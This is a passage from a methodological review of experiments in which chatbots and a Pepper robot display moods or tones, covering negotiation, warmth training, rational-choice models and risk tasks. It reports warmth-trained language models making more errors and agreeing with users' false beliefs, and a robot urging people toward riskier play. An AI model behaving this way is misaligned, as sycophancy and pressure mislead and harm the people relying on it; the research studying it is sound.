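The sellers' behavior matters more for studies with people, because people would usually be the buyers. Angry sellers cut their price by about 12% of the retail price per round, compared with 6% for neutral sellers, despite the instruction to resist discounts. A person bargaining with the angry seller would see different prices as well as a different tone, so either could explain a change in that person's offers. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond to such prompts differently, so it makes sense to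 check each model before using it.

### Warmer models that make more mistakes

A change of tone can also affect accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer. They trained each model on 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, after GPT-4o had rewritten the replies in a warm style. They instructed GPT-4o to keep every factual detail and change only the style, and compared a sample of 50 rewritten replies with the originals to make sure it had done so. The instructions appear in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

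The warm models still gave more wrong answers. Across tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, from starting rates between 4% and 35%. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other causes. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but after adjusting for length the gap was still 6.99 points. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply damaged them. The researchers also trained three of the models in the same way on replies rewritten in a cold style, and those models were about as accurate as the originals or better. This makes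 warmth the most likely cause, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

The models are from 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. GPT-4o could make an existing reply warmer while keeping its facts, but a model trained on those warmer replies got more facts wrong when it wrote new ones. Whatever the size of the effect, having a model rewrite a fixed message is therefore safer for experiments than having a warm model and a neutral model each write their own answer.

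In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people to answer six multiple-choice questions with help from a warm or a neutral chatbot. They decided in advance that each person would see three right answers and three wrong ones. People agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Because both chatbots were wrong equally often, the extra agreement can't come from a difference in accuracy. In a live system, a warm model could both give more wrong answers and make people more likely to accept them.

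Researchers can also vary tone and content separately and test every combination. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) tested this with 224 people who discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral, and it either moved towards the user's opinion or kept a balanced view. Moving towards the user's opinion lowered trust when the chatbot was complimentary and raised it when the chatbot was neutral. A study that compared only a flattering, agreeable chatbot with a neutral, balanced one would have missed this. The study did not fully separate tone from content, because the complimentary chatbot praised people's reasoning, and praise is a judgement as well as a tone. It also measured trust rather than decisions.

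### Letting the model write only the wording

A researcher who wants a live model's natural language without its side effects can let the model write the messages but not make the decisions. For example, the machine might be a seller.

1. Fixed rules set every offer. The seller opens at $100, comes down $5 each round and stops at $70, whatever its mood.
2. A program writes a plain message, such as "My price is now ___", and the language model rewrites it in the assigned mood. The program fills in the price afterwards, so the model can't change it. The model never receives the $70 limit, so it can't give it away.
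3. The neutral group's messages go through the same model with an instruction to stay neutral. Otherwise the groups would differ in who wrote the text as well as in mood.
4. Software rejects any message that contains an extra number or is much longer than the plain version, and sends a prewritten line in the same mood instead.
5. Raters who don't know the purpose of the study or the assigned mood score the messages. One group rates the mood, and a different group lists every fact, promise and piece of advice.
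6. The researcher saves every message, including the rejected ones, along with the prompt, the settings and the exact version of the model.

The raters in step 5 would catch an angry message such as "I've come down twice already and I'm sick of it," because it also reminds the buyer of two earlier concessions that the neutral message doesn't mention.

These raters should list what a message states, not guess the seller's lowest price. Anger may itself make people think that price is higher, as it did in the negotiation experiment by Xiao and colleagues. That inference is one of the effects under study, so removing every message that produces it might leave no effect to find.

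A seller that makes fixed offers can seem unnatural because it ignores what the buyer says. The seller can instead follow rules that respond to the buyer, such as matching each concession. The rules are then the same in every condition, but the prices they produce may differ. If the seller's anger makes people open with a lower offer, the two groups will face different prices from the second round on. The buyer's first offer therefore gives the cleanest comparison in this design.

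### Changing the tone of an AI's explanations

Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, used rewritten text to study whether tone affects people's judgements. They ran three online experiments, each with the AI in a different role. Participants first rated items with no explanation from the AI, then with an explanation in a neutral tone, and finally with one in a randomly assigned tone. All three experiments included neutral, formal, authoritative and humorous tones. The film experiment also included a romantic tone, and the other two included a casual one. The researchers measured the effect of tone as the change between the second and third ratings.

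| Role of the AI | Participants | What they rated | Overall effect of tone on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that advertises fictional films | 292 | How much they wanted to see each film | Not significant (p = 0.18) |
| Second opinion on controversial topics | 338 | How strongly they agreed | Significant (p = 0.002) |
| Expert that predicts reoffending | 215 | Each defendant's risk, from 1 to 10 | Not significant (p = 0.95) |

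Humour accounted for the effect on opinions. All the explanations supported one side of the topic, and the humorous versions moved people away from that side compared with the neutral, formal and authoritative ones. In the second and third experiments, tone also affected how confident people were, although no two tones differed significantly in pairwise comparisons.

The evidence about which users respond to tone is weaker. Okoso and colleagues conclude that older people were more susceptible to tone. The significant results supporting this come from the film experiment, where older participants responded better to a formal tone (r = 0.31, where r is a correlation from −1 to 1) and worse to a romantic one (r = −0.31). Gender appeared to matter for films and for risk scores, but again no pair of groups differed significantly. None of the five personality traits correlated significantly with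 the effect of tone in any experiment.

Some participants got the neutral tone twice, so the researchers could see how much ratings shift when people simply repeat the task. Everyone else got their assigned tone right after a neutral one, so the experiment measured reactions to a change in tone, which may be more noticeable than a tone that is there from the start.

The rewriting is a more serious problem. The researchers told GPT-4o to leave the content unchanged, but their examples show that it didn't always do so. Cancelling student debt "can reduce" financial stress in the neutral text and "will decisively reduce" it in the authoritative one. The humorous text replaces the claim that graduates would contribute more to the economy with a joke about the economy having its morning coffee. People may have agreed less because the joke put them off, or because the argument was weaker. In the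 third experiment, one defendant's drink-driving offence raises the risk "slightly" in the neutral version and "moderately" in the formal one.

These are also tones rather than moods, and an authoritative tone need not express any feeling. Participants received $2.50 whatever they answered, so their ratings had no consequences for them. The study is good evidence that wording can affect stated opinions and that the effect depends on the task, but it is weaker evidence about mood or about decisions that have consequences for the people making them.

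### Checking that people noticed the mood

A manipulation check tests whether participants perceived the mood the researcher intended. A common tool is the Self-Assessment Manikin, in which people choose from rows of simple cartoon figures to rate someone's valence (how happy they are), arousal (how excited) and dominance (how in control). The Pepper players used it to rate their own mood before and after the game, and the robot's mood afterwards.

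Players rated the encouraging robot as much happier than the discouraging one (p < 0.0001), and as more optimistic and cheerful. The difference in the players' own happiness was less clear (p = 0.037). They found the two robots equally humanlike. This is useful to know because a good check covers things that should stay the same as well as the mood that should change. The robot's perceived arousal should also have stayed the same, so the difference in it was a flaw. Asking players how useful the remarks seemed as advice would show whether they took "confused" as feedback.

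Passing the check shows that people perceived the mood, but not that it influenced them. In the opinion experiment by Okoso and colleagues, 179 people noticed the change of tone and gave a relevant answer about it. Of these, 88 said it had not affected their decisions and 74 said it had. These answers are only people's own accounts of why they decided as they did. The evidence of influence is the difference in decisions between randomly assigned groups.

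The check fails if players can't tell a cheerful robot from a gloomy one. If both groups also make the same choices, the experiment may not have tested the effect of mood. But a clear difference in decisions still counts when the check fails, because people can sometimes respond to a cue they don't consciously notice.

The timing of the check also matters. Asking players about the robot's mood before the game would tell them what the study is about. Asking afterwards avoids this, but someone who has just lost may judge the robot more harshly. One solution is to also have other people rate the display in advance. For *Deal Me Maybe*, seven people read the agents' messages, and their judgements matched the intended emotions 72% to 86% of the time.

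The main comparison should include everyone assigned to each mood, even participants who failed the check. Dropping them on the grounds that the treatment never reached them can undo the random assignment. If scorn is easy to notice and encouragement is easy to miss, dropping people leaves nearly everyone in the scornful group but only the most attentive people in the encouraging one, and attentive people may play better whatever the machine's mood.

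## Measuring rationality and strategy in a competitive game

Researchers also have to measure whether players who notice a machine's mood decide differently. The Pepper experiment used Guards and Treasures, a game in which the best choice in every round can be calculated from numbers on the screen. Researchers can therefore calculate how much worse each choice was than the best one. This is much harder in an ordinary sale because nobody knows exactly what each product was worth to the customer.

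### The Guards and Treasures game

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, describe the original game, which simulates an attack on Los Angeles International Airport and its eight terminals. The player sees eight gates and knows that guards protect three of them, but not which three. For each gate, the screen displays a reward R, which the player wins if the gate is unguarded, a penalty Y, which the player loses if it is guarded, and the probability g of a guard. The expected payoff of a gate is:

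U = R(1 − g) − gY

In the Pepper version, R and Y are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Anyone with a calculator could find the best gate, but a person comparing 24 numbers in their head will often have to estimate.

This is a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to a random guarding plan and an attacker sees the probabilities before choosing a target. Pepper was the defender and used an optimal guarding strategy regardless of its mood or what the player did.

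Although Pepper was an opponent, players didn't need to predict its moves, because the screen showed them the guard probabilities. They could learn nothing more from its scorn about which gates had guards, so its mood had little room to affect their decisions through inference. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a displayed mood disturbs people's calculations, or their willingness to calculate, rather than how they reason about an opponent.

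Players also saw no results until they finished all the rounds, so they couldn't check the robot's remarks against their score. This may have made the remarks easier to believe. One discouraged player told the researchers that the robot "kept making me doubt myself".

### Turning choices into a rationality score

The simplest measure would be how often a player picks the best gate. But this counts a choice worth 0.1 points less than the best one as just as bad as a choice worth 5 points less. The quantal response model takes the size of the mistake into account. It assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability of choosing gate i out of n gates is:

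q(i) = exp(λU(i)) / [exp(λU(1)) + … + exp(λU(n))]

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If λ is zero, every term equals 1 and the player chooses at random. As λ grows, the player chooses the best gate more often, and in the limit always chooses it.

Roth and colleagues estimated λ at 0.58 for encouraged players and 0.51 for discouraged ones. The table applies those values to an invented round with three gates.

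| Gate | R | Y | g | Expected payoff | Chosen at λ = 0.58 | Chosen at λ = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 27% | 29% |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 68% | 65% |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 5% | 7% |

At λ = 0.58, for example, the term for gate 2 is exp(0.58 × 3.6), or about 8.07. The terms for gates 1 and 3 are 3.19 and 0.63. Gate 2's share is 8.07 / (8.07 + 3.19 + 0.63), which is 68%.

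Weighting each gate's payoff by its probability gives an average of 2.94 points per round at λ = 0.58 and 2.84 at λ = 0.51. The lower λ reduces the score by about 0.1 points per round, or 3.4 points over 35 rounds. Perfect play would earn 3.6 points per round and random play 1.6, so the reduction is about 5% of the difference between perfect and random play.

Luck affects any one player's score far more than a difference of 3.4 points. Someone who picked gate 2 in all 35 rounds would expect 126 points, with a standard deviation of about 17 points because guards sometimes turn up. Even if the 3.4-point difference is real, it is hard to see in final scores, which is a good reason to analyse choices instead.

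### How the fit works

Researchers can't observe λ directly, so they estimate it by maximum likelihood, finding the value that makes the player's choices most probable. If c(r) is the gate the player chose in round r, the estimate is the λ that maximises the sum of log q(c(r)) over all rounds.

If a player faces the three example gates ten times and picks gate 2 six times, gate 1 three times and gate 3 once, the most likely λ is about 0.41. At that value, the model predicts shares of 59% for gate 2, 31% for gate 1 and 10% for gate 3.

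The player's ten choices had an average expected payoff of 2.68 points, and 0.41 is the λ at which the model predicts the same average. The two averages match because the fitted λ is where the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero. The exception is a player who does worse than random, whose fitted λ is zero if λ can't be negative. If everyone faces the same rounds, λ therefore only restates the average expected payoff of the gates each player chose, and adds no information about why they chose them.

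### What λ cannot separate

Very different players can end up with almost the same λ. In the three-gate example, a player who makes small errors throughout might score 0.58, as might one who plays perfectly for the first two-thirds of the game, then gets tired and clicks at random for the rest.

Caution can lower λ too. Suppose the round has a fourth gate with a reward of 3, a penalty of 1 and a 5% chance of a guard. It is worth 2.8 points, less than gate 2, but it is very safe. A cautious player who always picks it makes no errors by their own standards, yet gets a λ of about 0.48. Without that gate, the same player would pick gate 2 and look perfectly rational, so whether risk aversion lowers λ depends on which gates the game offers. A taste for risk can also lower λ. Someone who always picks gate 1 for its larger prize gets a λ of only 0.13 in the three-gate game.

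One possible solution is to estimate risk aversion and random error together, but *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) shows why the standard formulas can make this unreliable. In the paper's example, Anne is estimated to be more risk-averse and less error-prone than Bob. Offered a sure $8 or an even chance of $4 or $12, she takes the sure amount 60% of the time and he takes it 57% of the time. When all the amounts are tripled, the same estimates predict that Bob will take the sure amount more often than Anne, at 65% against 62%, even though his estimated risk aversion is lower.

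Players may also differ in how much they care about points. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which compares how people and ChatGPT update their beliefs, points out that its model of choice contains only the ratio of reward to noise. People who are paid more for right answers can therefore seem less error-prone when they simply care more about the reward. Similarly, players whom Pepper encouraged may have put more effort into earning points, since they liked the activity more than discouraged players did (p = 0.008). The robot's remarks would then have affected players' motivation without reducing the discouraged group's ability to reason.

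Finally, λ depends on the units. If every payoff were ten times as large, the same choices would give a λ one-tenth as large. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), a study of markets for AI models, uses a value of 1,000 for the same parameter because its payoffs are fractions of a cent. It cites estimates of 4 to 16 for people when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Payoffs in Guards and Treasures can run from −10 to 10, so 0.58 and 0.51 become about 11.7 and 10.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, within the range cited for people.

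### Estimating what players care about

A cautious player and a careless one can have the same λ, but they should respond differently to guards. The subjective utility quantal response model, or SUQR, tries to capture this by replacing expected payoff with a weighted sum of the three numbers on the screen:

Score = w₁ × reward + w₂ × penalty + w₃ × guard probability

The score then replaces λU in the quantal response formula. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues introduced the model in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013) and estimated weights of 0.37 for reward, 0.15 for penalty and −9.85 for guard probability. They entered penalty as a negative number, so its positive weight means larger penalties deter people.

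According to these weights, players wanted about 2.7 extra points of reward to accept a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of a guard. For gate 2, 1 extra point would keep the expected payoff the same. People avoided guards more than the payoffs justified, which would count as irrationality under a single λ.

The weighted sum described people's choices better than the ordinary model did, although a rational player would multiply rewards by probabilities, not add them. Nguyen and colleagues tested both models on 100 sets of payoffs, checking whether the predicted distribution of choices was statistically compatible with the real one. The ordinary model passed in 8% of cases and SUQR in 51%. A version of SUQR with two more weights, for the defender's rewards and penalties, passed in 44%. So λ, as the Pepper experiment used it, comes from a model that usually fails to predict which gates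 people choose in this game, though it can still summarise how well they chose.

SUQR doesn't fully separate priorities from consistency either. If all three weights double, the player has the same priorities but follows them more closely. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 1 because only the product of λ and the weights affects the predictions. Researchers should compare priorities using the ratios between weights. The raw sizes are also misleading because guard probability runs from 0 to 1 while rewards run from 1 to 10, so guard probability needs a larger weight to have the same influence.

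### The pilot with two players

In the 2018 pilot, two people played 35 rounds against Pepper, which encouraged one and discouraged the other. Roth and colleagues expected the encouraged player to be more rational, but that player had a λ of 0.000000006, practically zero, while the discouraged player had a λ of 0.128.

They described the encouraged player's choices as almost uniformly random, but the estimate doesn't establish that because they did not allow λ to go below zero. Any player whose chosen gates were worth no more than random picks would get a λ of about zero, including one who systematically chased big prizes behind well-guarded gates. The discouraged player's score was not high either. In the three-gate example, a player with a λ of 0.128 chooses the best gate 42% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

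Each condition had only one participant, so any difference in results between the moods could simply reflect differences between the people. Roth and colleagues recognised this. They suggested that a negative mood might make people more rational, but said that the data could be an anomaly and that they could not yet draw any conclusions.

The pilot also included a proposal to add mood to the model as a third property of each gate, alongside its reward and penalty, equal to 1 if the robot was encouraging and 0 if it was discouraging. This cannot work as written because the robot's mood is the same for all eight gates in a round, so it multiplies every term in the formula by the same number, which cancels out. Mood can make a difference only if it changes λ or the weights. In the main experiment, the team allowed for this by fitting the model separately for each mood.

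### The experiment with forty players

The main experiment had 40 participants from the local community, with an average age of 27. Half played 35 rounds against the encouraging Pepper and half against the discouraging one.

| Measure | Encouraged (20 people) | Discouraged (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Players who scored more than the robot | 15 | 16 |
| Weight on reward | 0.36 | 0.30 |
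| Weight on penalty | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Weight on guard probability | −11.10 | −9.94 |

The direction was the opposite of the pilot's. Encouraged players had the higher λ, but one more discouraged player than encouraged player beat the robot. Roth and colleagues found no significant difference in wins and no effect of mood on the weights. Both groups became more rational as the game went on, the encouraged group more so, and both paid more attention to penalties.

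The difference in play looks even smaller in SUQR's predictions. With each group's fitted weights, the model predicts that encouraged players would choose gate 2 in the three-gate example 91% of the time and discouraged players 90%. Gate 2 is an easy choice for anyone who avoids guards, so other rounds could show a larger gap. Still, SUQR, the better-fitting model, gives little evidence that the two groups followed different strategies.

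The remarks clearly changed how players rated the robot's mood, but the evidence that they changed the players' own mood is weaker. Encouraged players reported feeling happier after the game (p = 0.037), but no more excited or in control. The researchers made at least a dozen such comparisons between the groups, so a p-value this low would be unsurprising even if the robot had no effect on anyone's mood.

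In interviews, 12 of the 40 players said the robot's goal was to distract them. These were eight of the 20 players in the discouraged group and four of the 20 in the encouraged group. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. One encouraged player compared the experience to doing homework while a friend kept talking.

### Is the difference in λ real?

Roth and colleagues reported no significance test or margin of error for the two values of λ. They pooled 700 choices from each group and fitted one λ to all of them. The choices came from only 20 people, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other, so a proper test of the difference would need to treat people, not choices, as the independent units.

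Pooling also lets a few people determine the result. Suppose all 20 members of a group play the three-gate example with a λ of 0.58. If one of them chose at random instead, the pooled λ would fall to 0.53, and if two did, to about 0.49. So the entire gap between the encouraged and discouraged groups could come from one or two people who were bored, confused by the rules or unusually upset by the robot.

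There is some reason to expect such variation. Dehghani Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attackers in security games fall into distinct behavioural groups. In Freethink's *Trash-talking robots get under our skin*, Aaron Roth reports that some Pepper players ignored the robot, some traded insults with it, some became flustered, and a few enjoyed being put down by something so cute. If scorn harms only people who become flustered, a group average could understate the effect on them and overstate it for everyone else. Estimating λ separately for each player would have shown whether this happened.

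Results from the same game without any robot give an idea of how much λ varies for other reasons.

| Players | Opponent's mood | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier data reanalysed by Yang and colleagues | None | 0.76 |
| Online workers in Yang and colleagues | None | 0.55 |
| Online workers in Nguyen and colleagues | None | 0.77 |
| Intelligence experts in Nguyen and colleagues | None | 0.91 |
| Pepper players | Encouraging | 0.58 |
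| Pepper players | Discouraging | 0.51 |

Estimates of λ for two samples of ordinary players differed by 0.21 with no mood involved, nearly three times the gap between the two Pepper groups. The comparison is rough because the studies used different payoffs, which can affect λ. The Pepper groups played the same game under similar conditions, so they should be more alike, but with 20 people in each, they could easily differ by a few hundredths by chance.

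The experts in the table were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. Their λ was 0.14 higher than the online workers', about twice the gap between the Pepper groups. They earned a higher average expected payoff in 34 of 44 games, but the difference was statistically significant in only nine. If an advantage of that size is so hard to detect in individual games, 40 people are probably too few to establish a difference half as large.

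These earlier values of λ also can't make up for the lack of a neutral or silent robot, because the moods' apparent effects depend on which value is used for comparison. Compared with the online workers who scored 0.77, both moods seem to have made people less rational, but compared with those who scored 0.55, encouragement seems to have helped slightly and discouragement to have hurt slightly.

### The players who returned

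Some participants (about ten, judging by their questionnaire statistics) played a second session, in which the robot switched to the opposite mood. Their results complicate the main finding.

| Order of moods | λ in first session | λ in second session |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging, then discouraging | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Discouraging, then encouraging | 0.39 | 0.49 |

In the first session, the people who played more than once showed the reverse of the overall pattern. The discouraged players among them scored 0.17 higher, a gap more than twice as large as in the full sample. The full-sample result must therefore come from the people who played only once.

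The same group of players did better in both sessions, when discouraged in the first and when encouraged in the second. Although the second result seems to support the main finding, the simplest explanation is that this group contained stronger players and that everyone improved with practice.

We can roughly separate the effects of practice and mood if we assume that practice adds the same amount to everyone's λ and that encouragement adds a fixed amount compared with discouragement. Players who switched to encouragement gained 0.096, the sum of the two effects, while players who switched to discouragement gained 0.076, the practice effect minus the encouragement effect. This gives a practice effect of 0.086 and an encouragement effect of 0.010, the latter about an eighth of the gap between the main groups. With so few players, even the direction of the encouragement effect is uncertain.

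The direction of the difference depends on how the change is calculated. When Roth and colleagues averaged each player's percentage change, λ rose by 28% for those who switched to discouragement and by 21% for those who switched to encouragement. They suggest that encouragement in the first session may have kept players' spirits up in the second. That is possible, since moods last, but it makes the theory hard to test, because good play under an encouraging robot and improvement after the encouragement has stopped both count as evidence that encouragement works. Players who started with a lower λ also needed a smaller gain to show the same percentage increase.

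Roth and colleagues also report that these players became more strategic, because the sum of the absolute values of their three weights roughly doubled. Nearly all of that sum is the weight on guard probability. The larger sum could mean either that the players became more wary of guards or that they followed the same priorities more consistently.

### Competing explanations

The pilot and the main experiment gave opposite results. After the pilot, the team suggested that a negative mood could increase rationality. This fits Spatola's Stroop experiment, in which people controlled their attention better after meeting an unpleasant robot. After the main experiment, the team argued that encouraged people expect to choose well while discouraged people make more mistakes. Because both results had plausible explanations, the fact that the final one makes intuitive sense adds little to the evidence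 for it.

Distraction is another possible explanation. *The neurocognitive role of working memory load* reports that people made more random choices in a learning task when they also had to keep other information in mind. A player who resents an insult may similarly have less attention left for the 24 numbers. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis, describes a similar hypothesis, that a demanding second task should increase errors, and warns that on some tests those errors would look like a preference for or against risk. The distraction hypothesis would apply to Pepper only if scornful remarks occupied people more than friendly ones, which the experiment did not measure.

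Roth and colleagues also tried to explain why their players had a lower λ overall than the online workers in Nguyen's study. They pointed out that the Pepper players received a fixed payment, sat in an unfamiliar room and faced a talking robot. The online workers earned a bonus for playing well, and Nguyen and colleagues removed anyone who failed to choose an obviously best gate in two extra test games. All of these differences could matter, but the low λ may not need a special explanation. The workers in Yang's study earned one cent per point and had no robot in front of them, yet their λ was 0.55, almost the same as the 0.54 for all the Pepper players together.

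The fixed payment is a more serious problem for interpreting the result. Because players received no bonus, the example gap of 3.4 points cost them nothing, whereas at one cent per point it would have cost about 3 cents. The study therefore shows how people play when only their interest and pride are at stake, which may be when a robot's remarks have the most influence. People with more money at stake, such as a customer about to spend $500, have a stronger reason to ignore a salesperson's tone.

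### From a small gap to a headline

The main study's abstract states that a discouraging robot "causes a human to play a game less rationally". Its conclusion is slightly more careful, at least about encouragement, which it describes as "associated with" higher rationality. An experiment that assigns people to different robots can support a causal claim, but only after ruling out chance. Roth and colleagues did not test the difference in λ, the win counts differed slightly in the opposite direction, and the players who returned showed the reverse pattern in their first session. A fairer summary is that discouraged players chose slightly worse gates in this sample, and that the study can't show whether other players would do the same.

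The press coverage was less cautious. Gizmodo presented the study as proof that trash talk works even from a machine, and Freethink reported that people played better when the robot encouraged them. The BBC's *'Rude' robot able to distract gamers* said that Pepper "switched" between encouragement and insults, although each player heard only one kind in the main comparison. It also reported that people did worse when they thought the robot was trying to distract them. The study recorded how many people held that belief but did not compare their performance with that of other players.

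None of these articles gave the size of the effect, which was about a tenth of a point per round in a simple example. Their readers would probably not guess that 16 of the 20 people who heard the insults beat the robot.

### Later uses of λ

No direct replication of the Pepper experiment appears to have been published. Later researchers have used λ with machines, but mostly to describe how the machines play.

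Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, estimated λ for language models that played games against each other. They treat λ as a summary of how closely choices follow a chosen payoff formula, and they say explicitly that it does not measure underlying rationality. They decline to compare their values with human ones, partly because of the problem of units and partly because they had to invent a formula for what each move was worth to a player who expected more rounds. A low λ could therefore mean that the model played badly or that the formula was wrong.

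Their study corrects their own earlier version, which contained a mistake that any experiment with a live chatbot could repeat. A limit on reply length had caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. The analysis then treated those moves as the models' own strategy. In an experiment with people, a similar fault could make a machine in one mood play differently from a machine in the other without anyone noticing.

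*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses the formula in reverse, setting λ in advance to generate an imaginary opponent's past moves, which a language model then has to interpret. It first rescales the payoffs from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, so that a given λ means the same thing in different games. An experiment on mood could rescale payoffs in the same way to compare results from games with different stakes.

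Other experiments have studied people playing against language models, but without using λ or varying the model's mood. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, paid people to play a "beauty contest", in which everyone picks a number and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If all players reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same, they choose zero. The same people picked lower numbers against language models than against humans, and chose zero more often. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to be cooperative.

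In a game like this, people's choices depend on what they believe about the opponent. If a cheerful chatbot led players to expect it to reason less carefully, they might sensibly pick higher numbers. A researcher who assumed that zero was always the best choice would then record a lower λ and mistake a change in beliefs for a decline in rationality. Guards and Treasures avoids this error because players see the guard probabilities on the screen, but for the same reason it can't show whether a machine's mood changes what people expect from the machine.

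## Measuring risk-taking

λ can't separate caution from carelessness, so researchers need another measure to tell whether scorn makes people take more risks or fewer. They mainly use a game in which people inflate a balloon for money, choices between a sure sum and a gamble, and questions about how willing people are to take risks.

### The balloon task and its best policy

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, or balloon task, a person inflates a balloon on a screen one pump at a time. Each pump adds a penny to a temporary bank. The person can collect the money at any point and move on to the next balloon, but they lose the money if the current balloon bursts first. A session usually has 30 balloons.

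In the standard version, the chance of a burst is 1/128 on the first pump, 1/127 on the second, and so on, until the balloon is certain to burst on the 128th. The chance of surviving two pumps is 127/128 × 126/127 = 126/128. In general, the chance of surviving k pumps is (128 − k)/128. Someone who plans to stop after k pumps earns k pence if the balloon survives and nothing if it bursts, so the plan is worth, on average:

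V(k) = k(128 − k)/128

| Planned pumps | Chance that the balloon survives | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87.5% | 14p |
| 32 | 75% | 24p |
| 64 | 50% | 32p |
| 96 | 25% | 24p |

The best plan is to stop after 64 pumps, which earns 32 pence on average. After 63 pumps, there are 65 equally likely points at which the balloon could burst. The next pump loses 63 pence in one of those cases and gains a penny in the other 64, so it is just worth making. After 64 pumps, another would lose 64 pence in one case and gain a penny in 63, so it is better to stop.

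Most people stop well before the optimal number of pumps. Younger adults typically make about half that number, according to *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults*. At 32 pumps they earn an average of 24 pence per balloon, and at 40 they would earn 27.5. A typical player would therefore do better by taking more risk. A machine that makes people bolder will seem to improve their decisions in this game, although the same boldness would lose them money in a game where people already took too many risks.

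Experimenters usually don't tell people the odds that a balloon will burst. Someone who stops at 20 pumps may dislike risk or may believe that balloons burst early, and an AI system's expressed mood could affect either. Luck on the first few balloons also shapes what people believe about the rest, so *Heat stress impacts affective processes and risk-taking behaviour* gave everyone the same burst points on the first three.

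### What burst balloons hide

When a balloon bursts at pump 30, the researcher knows that the person was willing to make 30 pumps, but not how many more they would have made. Counting it as 30 underestimates how much risk they were willing to take. The usual correction is the adjusted average, which is the average number of pumps on balloons that didn't burst.

This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose someone plans 40 pumps on half their balloons and 80 on the other half, for an average of 60. The average across all balloons will be about 45, and the adjusted average will be about 54. The adjusted average is still too low because 62.5% of the 80-pump balloons burst, compared with 31% of the 40-pump ones, so it excludes more of the balloons on which the person planned to take more risk.

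Pleskac, Wallsten and colleagues, in *Development of an Automatic Response Mode to Improve the Clinical Utility*, proposed a version of the task that avoids the problem. People state in advance how many pumps they want, and the computer then makes them. This reveals the plan even when the balloon bursts, but it removes the repeated temptation to go on, which may be when a machine's mood has the most influence. Coon and Lee (2021) keep the original task and change the analysis. They treat a burst as a censored measurement, meaning the true value lies beyond the last one observed. Medical researchers treat the survival times of patients who are still alive when a study ends in the same way.

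### Sure sums and self-reports

People choosing between a sure sum and a gamble see the odds on the screen, so they have nothing to learn and no data go missing. A common format is the price list, in which the gamble stays the same while the sure sum changes from row to row. Suppose the gamble is a 50% chance of 100 tokens. A person who prefers it to a sure 40 tokens but not to a sure 50 values it at between 40 and 50. Its expected payoff is 50, so that person is somewhat averse to risk.

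Researchers can also give the options equal expected payoffs, so that choosing the riskier one is neither better nor worse play. This isn't possible in the balloon task. The main weakness of price lists is that inconsistent answers don't clearly show how much a person values the gamble. About 40% of people answered inconsistently in the emoji experiment by Ng and colleagues.

The easiest way to measure risk-taking is to ask people about it. Several of the robot studies asked whether people are generally "fully prepared to take risks" or try to avoid them. The answers don't always match behaviour. *The Robot Made Me Do It* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2021) found almost no correlation (0.06) between students' answers and their number of pumps. *Tactile interaction with a robot leads to increased risk-taking* (Ren and Belpaeme, 2022) found a correlation of 0.44. Its participants inflated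 120 balloons each instead of 30, which gives a steadier measure of behaviour and may explain part of the difference. Because the question is about people's general tendencies, it is a poor way to detect a change that a robot caused ten minutes earlier. It is more useful before an experiment, to check that the groups start out alike.

### A robot that urged people on

Hanoch and colleagues randomly assigned 180 students to do the balloon task alone, beside a Pepper robot that gave the instructions and then stayed silent, or beside a Pepper that urged them to take more risk. In the third group, the robot spoke when a student stopped before 50 pumps and when a balloon burst, with lines such as "Why did you stop pumping?" Students kept the money they won.

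| Compared with students who played alone | Urged by Pepper |
|---|---|
| Median number of pumps | 1.23 times as many |
| Median number of bursts | 1.38 times as many |
| Average earnings | 1.20 times as much |

Students beside the silent robot played much like those who were alone, so Pepper's presence doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers concluded that the urged students earned more, despite bursting more balloons, because they didn't become more cautious after a burst. To measure this, they divided the number of pumps on the balloon after a burst by the number on the balloon before it. The median ratio was 0.81 for students who played alone, meaning they pumped less after a burst. It was 0.94 with the silent robot and 1.13 with the urging one, neither significantly different from 1. Because the urging robot also spoke after bursts, its students may simply have been doing what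 it had just told them.

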